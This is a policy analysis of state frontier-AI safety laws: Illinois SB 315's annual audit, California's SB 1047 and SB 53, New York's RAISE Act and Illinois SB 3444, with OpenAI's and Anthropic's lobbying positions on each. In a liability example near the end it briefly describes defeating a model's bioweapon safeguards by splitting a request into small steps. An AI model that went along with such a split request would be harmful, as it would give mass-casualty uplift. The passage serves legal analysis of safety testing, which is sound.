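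- In the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), its president, John Dearie, wrote that no infrastructure for credible audits existed in Illinois or anywhere else. He expected inconsistent and even meaningless results. Meta, which SB 315 covers, and Amazon sit on the center's corporate advisory council.
- The Consumer Technology Association told Edly-Allen that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on standards, and urged Illinois to wait for results from California and New York.
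- Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told senators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance, Schweikert reports.

Some skeptics outside the industry questioned who would perform the audits. Before the Senate clarified who could serve as an auditor, Curran said he saw nothing in the bill "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor" from doing so. After the signing, the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) still complained that the law "describes a profession that does not exist."

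Opponents also argued that the audit would hurt small companies. Kudon said startups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance, and Bos wrote that large incumbents could handle the burden more easily. This is the weakest of the objections, because a startup past the $500 million revenue threshold could afford a lawyer.

### How supporters answered

Among supporters, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the 2028 start gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, about a year and a half, and that the law will encourage more people to learn frontier AI auditing. The second claim is plausible, since every large developer will need an auditor each year, but demand alone won't produce a common standard or a body that can discipline bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, list both among the things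 the field lacks. They propose an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that might sell audits or related services, and their interest in the field's growth makes their admission of its gaps more credible.

Didech told Capitol News Illinois that he had discussed the supply of auditors with House legal staff and that the legislature's AI working group had researched it. Legislators kept the requirement because they found a growing number of "small boutique firms" as well as large accounting firms that could do the work. He did not name any firm that had agreed to do it.

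The NYU center also argues that the audit is modest, because the auditor does not have to decide what makes a model safe, which experts still dispute. This answers much of the complaint about missing standards. In the bioweapons example, the auditor needs good access and some technical knowledge to establish that a test did not happen, but not an industry-wide safety benchmark. Linero still has a point about the harder parts of the job, such as assessing internal controls, which will take judgment.

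Auditors can also use general standards. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims about subjects other than past financial results. The standard sets out each party's role and assumes that there are criteria to measure against. For a compliance audit, the Act and the developer's framework can supply many of those criteria. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has an obvious reason to say that the tools are ready, but ISAE 3000 still weakens the claim that auditors would have to invent everything.

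Illinois is not the first government to order audits in a new area. Cooley compares the requirement to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society and undergo independent audits.

The audit is workable because it is modest, but that also limits its value. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability." He worried that modest rules could become the permanent norm. The NYU center wants other states to set standards for what a safety framework must achieve, which Illinois largely leaves to the developers.

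### Standards and guidance since July 2026

The Act does not direct the emergency agency to write an auditing standard. Ten days after the signing, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested that the agency issue nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Such guidance would reduce the risk that a developer hires the wrong auditor in good faith.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published best practices for third-party evaluators. OpenAI had published its own advice in May, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Both concern model evaluations, so they would mainly help an Illinois auditor judge whether a developer had carried out a promised test properly.

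California has gone further than Illinois toward regulating auditors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom approved one law to develop standards for organizations that verify AI systems and another to create a state registry of AI auditors, MLex (2026) reports. The software trade group BSA objected that California was moving too fast and should build on national and international work. Much of the case against SB 315 was similar, with critics objecting that Illinois required audits without first creating standards or a way to certify auditors.

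As of late October, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk was one the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It is voluntary, and the institute is updating it. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The California registry could affect Illinois audits sooner, because the coalition reports that California will bar unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the firms they hire to satisfy Illinois may have to register in California first.

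## California's SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025)

California legislators put annual outside audits into two AI safety bills, both written by Senator Scott Wiener, before Illinois enacted its own audit requirement. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He signed SB 53 in 2025, after legislators had removed the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote to the state about these proposals, and their letters show what they had resisted before they endorsed SB 315.

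### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with some models built by retraining them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms," such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage.

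Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, which later laws call a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, whereas SB 315 has no comparable ban.

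The bill would also have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the size thresholds. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

SB 1047 would have required an independent audit every year from January 1, 2026, sixteen months after the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed a 2028 start in an earlier round of amendments. The audit report would have had much the same contents as one under SB 315, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy.

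The California audit would have been more demanding in several ways:

- The auditor would have checked compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care. That would have meant judging whether precautions were good enough, as well as whether the company had kept its promises.
- The Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have issued binding regulations on how to conduct audits.
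- The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report, and could have sought fines from auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly.
- Developers would have had to write their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them. This would have dealt with the vague promises that could defeat an Illinois audit.

SB 1047's liability terms were also much heavier than SB 315's. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, those caps would have been $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million and $3 million under SB 315. The attorney general could also have sought damages,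 punitive damages and court orders, and a developer could not have used its contracts to shift liability to customers.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company with a weak protocol would therefore have had a harder time defending itself in court after a disaster.

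### OpenAI's opposition and Anthropic's two letters

OpenAI opposed the bill on August 21, 2024, a week before its final passage. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon wrote that states competing with the federal government for scarce experts would weaken both, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California. He saw a role for states in matters such as deepfakes, hiring bias and data center construction.

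Kwon did not mention audits, the shutdown requirement or the penalties. He mentioned the safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and the new board only to say that such work belonged to the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was nearly fair, because OpenAI's objection would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk, even a mild one.

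In a July 23, 2024, letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency with less experience might require the wrong things.

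Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol but letting them decide what went into it. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic wrote that a laptop's maker cannot prevent someone from using it to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

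This was a request for less regulation in advance and real liability afterward. Anthropic's other requests included:

- abolishing the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency;
- deleting the identity checks on cloud customers and a rule on uniform pricing;
- narrowing the whistleblower protections and removing contractors from them;
- extending the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

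The letter did not ask legislators to add, remove or change an audit.

Legislators then amended the bill. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rule and limited enforcement before harm occurs, but kept the cloud checks and the 72-hour deadline. On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" and added, "However, we are not certain of this." He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden. He didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter falls somewhat short of an endorsement.

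Amodei worried that the Government Operations Agency could now bind private auditors and that auditors would have to assess the open-ended standard of "reasonable care," which together could bring back the detailed state control that Anthropic had wanted removed. He wrote that the arrangement could produce clear standards and a working audit industry if done well, but could distract auditors from safety if done badly. Elsewhere in the letter, he named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable and complained that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed their safety plans. Anthropic had thus accepted the case for outside checks almost two years before SB 315, though it distrusted the rules California proposed for them.

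### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." He also said the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

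Newsom did not criticize the audit or liability terms. He also did not accept OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. Despite his objection about size, a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a test based on company revenue.

### How SB 53 gained and lost an audit

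After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report favored transparency backed by independent checks, or "trust but verify." Wiener's SB 53 followed many of its recommendations, but as of early July the bill did not require an audit.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53. In a July 16 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), committee staff compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. They acknowledged that there were few AI auditors and no agreed standards, which trade groups would also complain about in Illinois. To address this, they delayed the audits until 2030, arguing that four years' notice would give auditors time to prepare. They also argued that the government should help create a market for auditing when ordinary demand would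 not.

Under the July amendments, an auditor would have reported each year on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and on any parts of the protocol too vague to assess. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of models. The full report could have stayed private, unlike under SB 315. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary, which would have been exempt from public records requests.

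By September 5, SB 53 no longer required an audit. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributed this and other cuts to the concerns of the bill's opponents, without saying who had asked for which. The Chamber of Progress, CCIA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association had all registered opposition or demanded amendments in California, and all four later objected to SB 315's audit.

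Other cuts in the same rewriting explain parts of the Illinois law:

| | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as amended in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
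| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Most of the duties that remained, including the safety framework and incident reports, are also in SB 315. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. Outside evaluation of models is optional in both states. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that a developer would meet the transparency duty if it already publishes the required information in the documents it releases with its models.

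The final votes on SB 53 were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the version without the audit appeared. KQED (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) said that it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

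Anthropic also argued that the bill would formalize what the company and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. If every large developer had to disclose the same things, none could gain by disclosing less. Senator Scott Wiener's office had similarly described the bill as writing into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Anthropic's Fernandez made much the same argument for SB 315 in 2026.

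In the announcement, Anthropic listed three improvements it wanted later: a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail from developers about their tests and safeguards, and power for regulators to update the rules. It did not ask legislators to restore the audit, the addition it would later praise most in Illinois. That is a reason to doubt that its support for SB 315 was the next step in a plan to tighten state laws one at a time, although Anthropic did say in 2025 that it wanted to build on SB 53. It may have left the audit out because legislators had just removed it, or because it thought auditors were not ready, but it gave no reason in the announcement.

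On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom and its later support

As far as the published record shows, OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. Its main public intervention was a letter to Newsom dated August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with its rules if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53, which was then in the Assembly.

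Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate rules and that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, such as those needing classified or other sensitive information. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some 1,000 state proposals could create a patchwork of rules. It also asked California to exempt smaller developers, because "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

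The proposal would have helped OpenAI immediately, because the company had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the European code and already had a testing agreement with CAISI. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), a critical essay on the letter, called the request "regulatory arbitrage" and argued that it targeted the core of SB 53. The charge about motive is hard to prove, but Lehane's wording would have let a company meet California's requirements by signing a code or agreement, without requiring the state to check whether the company followed it. An agreement to let a federal agency test models also would not necessarily require a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers.

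California adopted a much narrower version of the idea. The September text of SB 53 added a clause, absent from the July text, that let the state's emergency office designate federal laws or guidance as equivalent to the bill, but only if they were at least as strict. It did not cover the European code. The clause appeared after OpenAI's letter, though no published document shows that the letter caused it. SB 315 contains a similar clause.

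In September 2026, OpenAI said that it "has supported" SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI meant that it supported SB 53 after it became law. The committee's analysis of September 11, 2025, listed Anthropic as a supporter and did not list OpenAI on either side, although staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

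OpenAI began referring to SB 53 favorably in 2026. In May it praised SB 315 for resembling the California and New York laws, and in June it cited SB 53 as a model for federal policy. It explicitly supported SB 53 in a LinkedIn post on August 21, 2026, almost eight months after the law took effect, and asked California to strengthen it. That support has some value, particularly because OpenAI asked for stricter terms, but it came too late to help the bill pass. However, "lobbied against" is stronger than the August 2025 letter alone would justify, since Lehane asked for another way to comply and did not ask Newsom to reject the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not describe any other lobbying.

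### The objections of 2024 and the Illinois law

SB 315 is closer to SB 53 than to the vetoed SB 1047, but it brings back SB 1047's annual audit and 72-hour deadline. It leaves out much of what the companies objected to in their 2024 letters.

| Feature of SB 1047 | Who objected in 2024 | In SB 315? |
|---|---|---|
| State regulation of catastrophic risk | OpenAI | Yes |
| Enforcement of general safety standards before harm | Anthropic | No; the state enforces disclosure and the developer's own framework |
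| New state body for frontier models | Both | No |
| Binding state regulations for auditors | Anthropic | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Anthropic | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Neither | No |
| Penalties based on training costs | Neither | No |
| Annual independent audit | Neither opposed the audit itself | Yes |

OpenAI made the larger reversal. In 2024 it objected to any state regulation of this subject, and SB 315 is state regulation enforced by a state attorney general. In Niedermeyer's Illinois testimony in April 2026, OpenAI still favored federal leadership but no longer concluded that states should stay out.

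Anthropic had less to reconsider, because SB 315 is close to the limited enforcement it proposed in July 2024. The bill lets companies write their own frameworks and penalizes them for breaking their commitments. Anthropic accepted the 72-hour deadline, which it had said was more likely to distract people handling an incident than to help them. Anthropic had also proposed liability for catastrophes in exchange for lighter rules, but SB 315 leaves that question to other laws.

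The Illinois audit also avoids both problems Amodei raised in August 2024. Auditors will not have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and no state agency will write binding rules for their work. NetChoice and other opponents treated the lack of official standards as a reason to reject the audit. That lack probably made the audit easier for Anthropic to accept, because the company had feared that a state would write bad standards.

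## New York's RAISE Act (2025 and 2026)

New York legislators also put an annual audit into a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the bill texts show that it was gone by June 2025, before the legislature passed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, which they did early in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the law when she signed it. Several accounts wrongly say the audit survived until the rewrite, which would mean the companies were welcoming a deal that removed it.

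### The bill that passed in June 2025

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores told Transformer that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he gave the top AI companies an early draft around the fall of 2024 and a second that December. He said some groups responded with "very substantive engagement."

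The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed on June 12, covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, regardless of their revenue. It could therefore have applied to a company like Safe Superintelligence, a startup that trains models but has little or nothing to sell. It also covered some smaller models that developers train on the output of larger ones, a technique called knowledge distillation.

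Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety framework, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

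The ban would have given New York a power that California lacks and Illinois did not adopt. Suppose a company's tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards often failed. New York's attorney general could have argued that releasing the model was itself illegal, asked a court to block the release and sought a fine of up to $10 million. Under SB 53 or SB 315, the state's attorney general would need to show that the company had breached its own framework or another specific duty.

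Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable." Amodei had raised a similar worry about the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047.

### What happened to the audit clause

Print A, an amended version of the Senate bill, dates from June 3, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Print A required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The text on the New York State Senate's website closely resembles the later Illinois clause. Both give newly covered companies 90 days to hire an auditor and require the same assessment of internal controls and of the authority of senior staff.

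Print A was stricter than SB 315 in three ways:

- Audits would have begun when the law took effect, 90 days after its enactment. Illinois gives developers about a year and a half.
- The auditor would have checked compliance with the release ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards, which would have meant judging how dangerous a model was.
- State officials could have obtained the audit report on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

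Print A also set looser rules for auditors. It did not require them to have any technical competence or bar financial ties between them and the developer, and it required them only to follow "best practices."

Print B, which the legislature passed nine days later, has no audit clause. The sponsors had also cut a section protecting whistleblowers and a duty for some companies to write a safety framework before training began. Bores explained that New York labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported at the time that the audit requirement was gone, and noted that California's expert report had recommended third-party audits the same week. The bill texts do not show why the audit clause was removed or who wanted it removed.

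Later descriptions often follow print A. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the passed bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the signed law as requiring an audit, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) said the 2026 amendment had dropped that requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York "initially passed" an audit requirement that disappeared after months of negotiations and heavy industry influence.

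These accounts are wrong about when the audit disappeared. The 2026 amendment, S.8828 on the New York State Senate's website, repeals the 2025 law "as proposed in" Senate bill 6953-B and its Assembly companion bill. The law that Hochul signed was therefore print B, which already lacked the audit. The mistake is easy to make. One advocate, who wrote *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* in December 2025, admitted to reading print A first by accident.

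The amended law doesn't require an audit either. Like SB 315, it makes large developers describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

The NYU center could still be right that industry influence led to the audit clause's removal, because companies had been commenting on drafts since 2024. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had also urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. But neither fact links a particular company to the audit clause.

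### The campaign against the bill

After the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hochul to veto it, according to Transformer's reporting, including *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. All three groups later fought SB 315.

The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that opposed SB 315 in Illinois, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the Act appeared more than six million times.

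The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Oracle and universities, wrote to legislators in June that the bill was "unworkable." It argued that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open source models, because developers would be held responsible for uses they could not control. This objection had some force against the release ban, since a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. But under print B, a developer was responsible for another person's misuse only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

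In November the alliance began an ad campaign that cost roughly $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people (Field, 2025, *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*). Field does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the alliance's members.

OpenAI's role is harder to establish. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, attacked the bill in ads against Bores's campaign for Congress, but OpenAI did not pay for the ads. None of the published accounts of the New York negotiations describes OpenAI itself lobbying Hochul or the sponsors to copy California. The American Prospect reports that OpenAI was among the firms that had input into weakening SB 53, which Hochul then used as her template. If so, OpenAI influenced New York's law indirectly, and the result suited its stated wish to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

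### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to change it in the next session through a chapter amendment. In early December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said that this went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, and that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

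The sponsors recovered part of what they had lost. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed, and won a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They also secured a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks. They gave up the release ban and the size test based on computing costs. The article does not list an audit as a gain or a loss, which fits the bill texts.

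| | Print A, June 3, 2025 | Print B, passed June 12, 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size test for the main duties | $100 million spent on training | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
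| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |

Hochul signed print B on December 19, 2025. In an accompanying memo, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that the sponsors had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions.

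Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. Print B was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, and that date had already passed, so the release ban may have been in force for about a week. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. SB 315 later adopted several of New York's additions, including the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statements and the fees on large developers.

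### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

The day after the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark posted on X that the company had not taken an official position but had several concerns (Zeff, 2025, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*). Clark thought that key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies." He also objected to the 72-hour deadline, the size of possible fines for minor violations, and the lack of a clear chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state took action. He wanted state bills to stick to transparency and not be too prescriptive, though ideally he wanted a single national rule.

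Gounardes told Zeff that the criticism "misses the mark." He was right about small companies, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training. Clark's complaint about definitions was stronger, because "safety incident" could include a model acting without a user's request, if that showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI did not respond to Zeff's request for comment.

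Both companies supported the law when Hochul signed it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Lehane told the New York Times that OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard, but that having New York and California together was "a big step in the right direction." Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, noted that two of the country's largest states had enacted "AI transparency legislation," according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Both companies also called for federal legislation. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have Congress write the three states' laws into a federal framework and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

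The agreed rewrite addressed much of Clark's criticism. It cut the maximum fines by 90%, narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties, but it kept the 72-hour deadline. These changes came mostly from copying SB 53, which Anthropic had already endorsed, so Clark's objections may not have caused them.

No public statement shows either company defending an audit requirement in New York. Clark spoke the day after the legislature passed a bill without one, and all the changes he wanted would have made the bill less burdensome or clearer. In December both companies welcomed a law with no audit requirement, and they endorsed SB 315 less than seven weeks after Hochul signed the final version. Their silence is only weak evidence that they opposed audits, because New York's bill had no audit clause for them to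 defend after June 2025. It does suggest that neither company was publicly pressing states to require audits before Illinois considered doing so. Anthropic may have supported the audit requirement in its feedback to the sponsors, which it did not publish in full.

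## Two rival Illinois bills in spring 2026: SB 3444 and SB 3261

Before OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 in May 2026, they supported competing bills in the Illinois Senate. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst AI disasters. Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which would have required annual audits. OpenAI later disavowed the liability protection, but its explanation for supporting the bill is hard to reconcile with what the bill would have done.

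### The liability safe harbor in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The six-page bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It had no revenue threshold, so a startup that trained such a model could have claimed the same protection as OpenAI.

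The safe harbor applied only to "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

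A court could not have held the developer liable for such a harm if the developer:

- did not cause it intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a transparency report when it released the model.

Several news accounts left out the duty to follow the protocol, which mattered because a developer that skipped a promised test would have lost the safe harbor. But each developer wrote its own protocol, and the bill required only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, such as testing and cybersecurity. The duty also ended at release, so a company that promised to monitor its model for misuse but stopped a month after launch could have kept the safe harbor.

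Developers could skip both documents for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee that it would differ materially from one they had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for protection from lawsuits by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency test its models. Lehane had asked California to accept nearly the same two substitutes in August 2025, but there they would have replaced disclosure duties.

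Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted toward the safe harbor. If a court had accepted California's SB 53 as similar enough, large developers could have qualified in Illinois by doing what California already required of them.

All of the bill's provisions would also have stopped applying if Congress passed a law, or a federal agency adopted regulations, with overlapping requirements for frontier developers. That would have ended the safe harbor, so developers would have needed a new one from Congress to stay protected.

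SB 3444 did not require any company to publish a protocol or a report. A developer that published neither would have faced only ordinary lawsuits. The bill created one violation, making a false or misleading certification to the attorney general about a federal testing agreement, and set no fine for it.

### A claim that would have failed

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and it runs the test before releasing a new model. Its testers ask only direct questions, so they miss that a user can defeat the safeguards by splitting a request into small steps. Competent testers would have tried this. A group then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people.

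The victims' families sue for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Under ordinary law, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. That would be difficult, but they could win. Under SB 3444, they would lose even if they proved both, because the developer had published its documents, kept its promise and been careless but not reckless.

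Recklessness generally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. The families would therefore need evidence such as an internal message showing that executives knew the safeguards failed and released the model anyway.

The bill would have given developers more protection in a larger disaster. If the same attack had killed 60 people and injured nobody else, the safe harbor would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence as usual.

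### OpenAI's support and the objections

Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444 in April. She argued that federal regulation was needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and that state laws could work if they moved toward "harmonization with federal systems," according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that drew on WIRED's reporting. Radice, OpenAI's spokesperson, said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Neither mentioned liability in the published quotations.

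Fernandez told Munis that Anthropic opposed the bill. He said that good transparency legislation should ensure public safety and accountability, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." "All" is an exaggeration, since reckless developers and those responsible for smaller disasters would have had no protection. But his objection is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 position in California that developers should share liability if a poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Under SB 3444, even a poor protocol could have helped a developer avoid liability.

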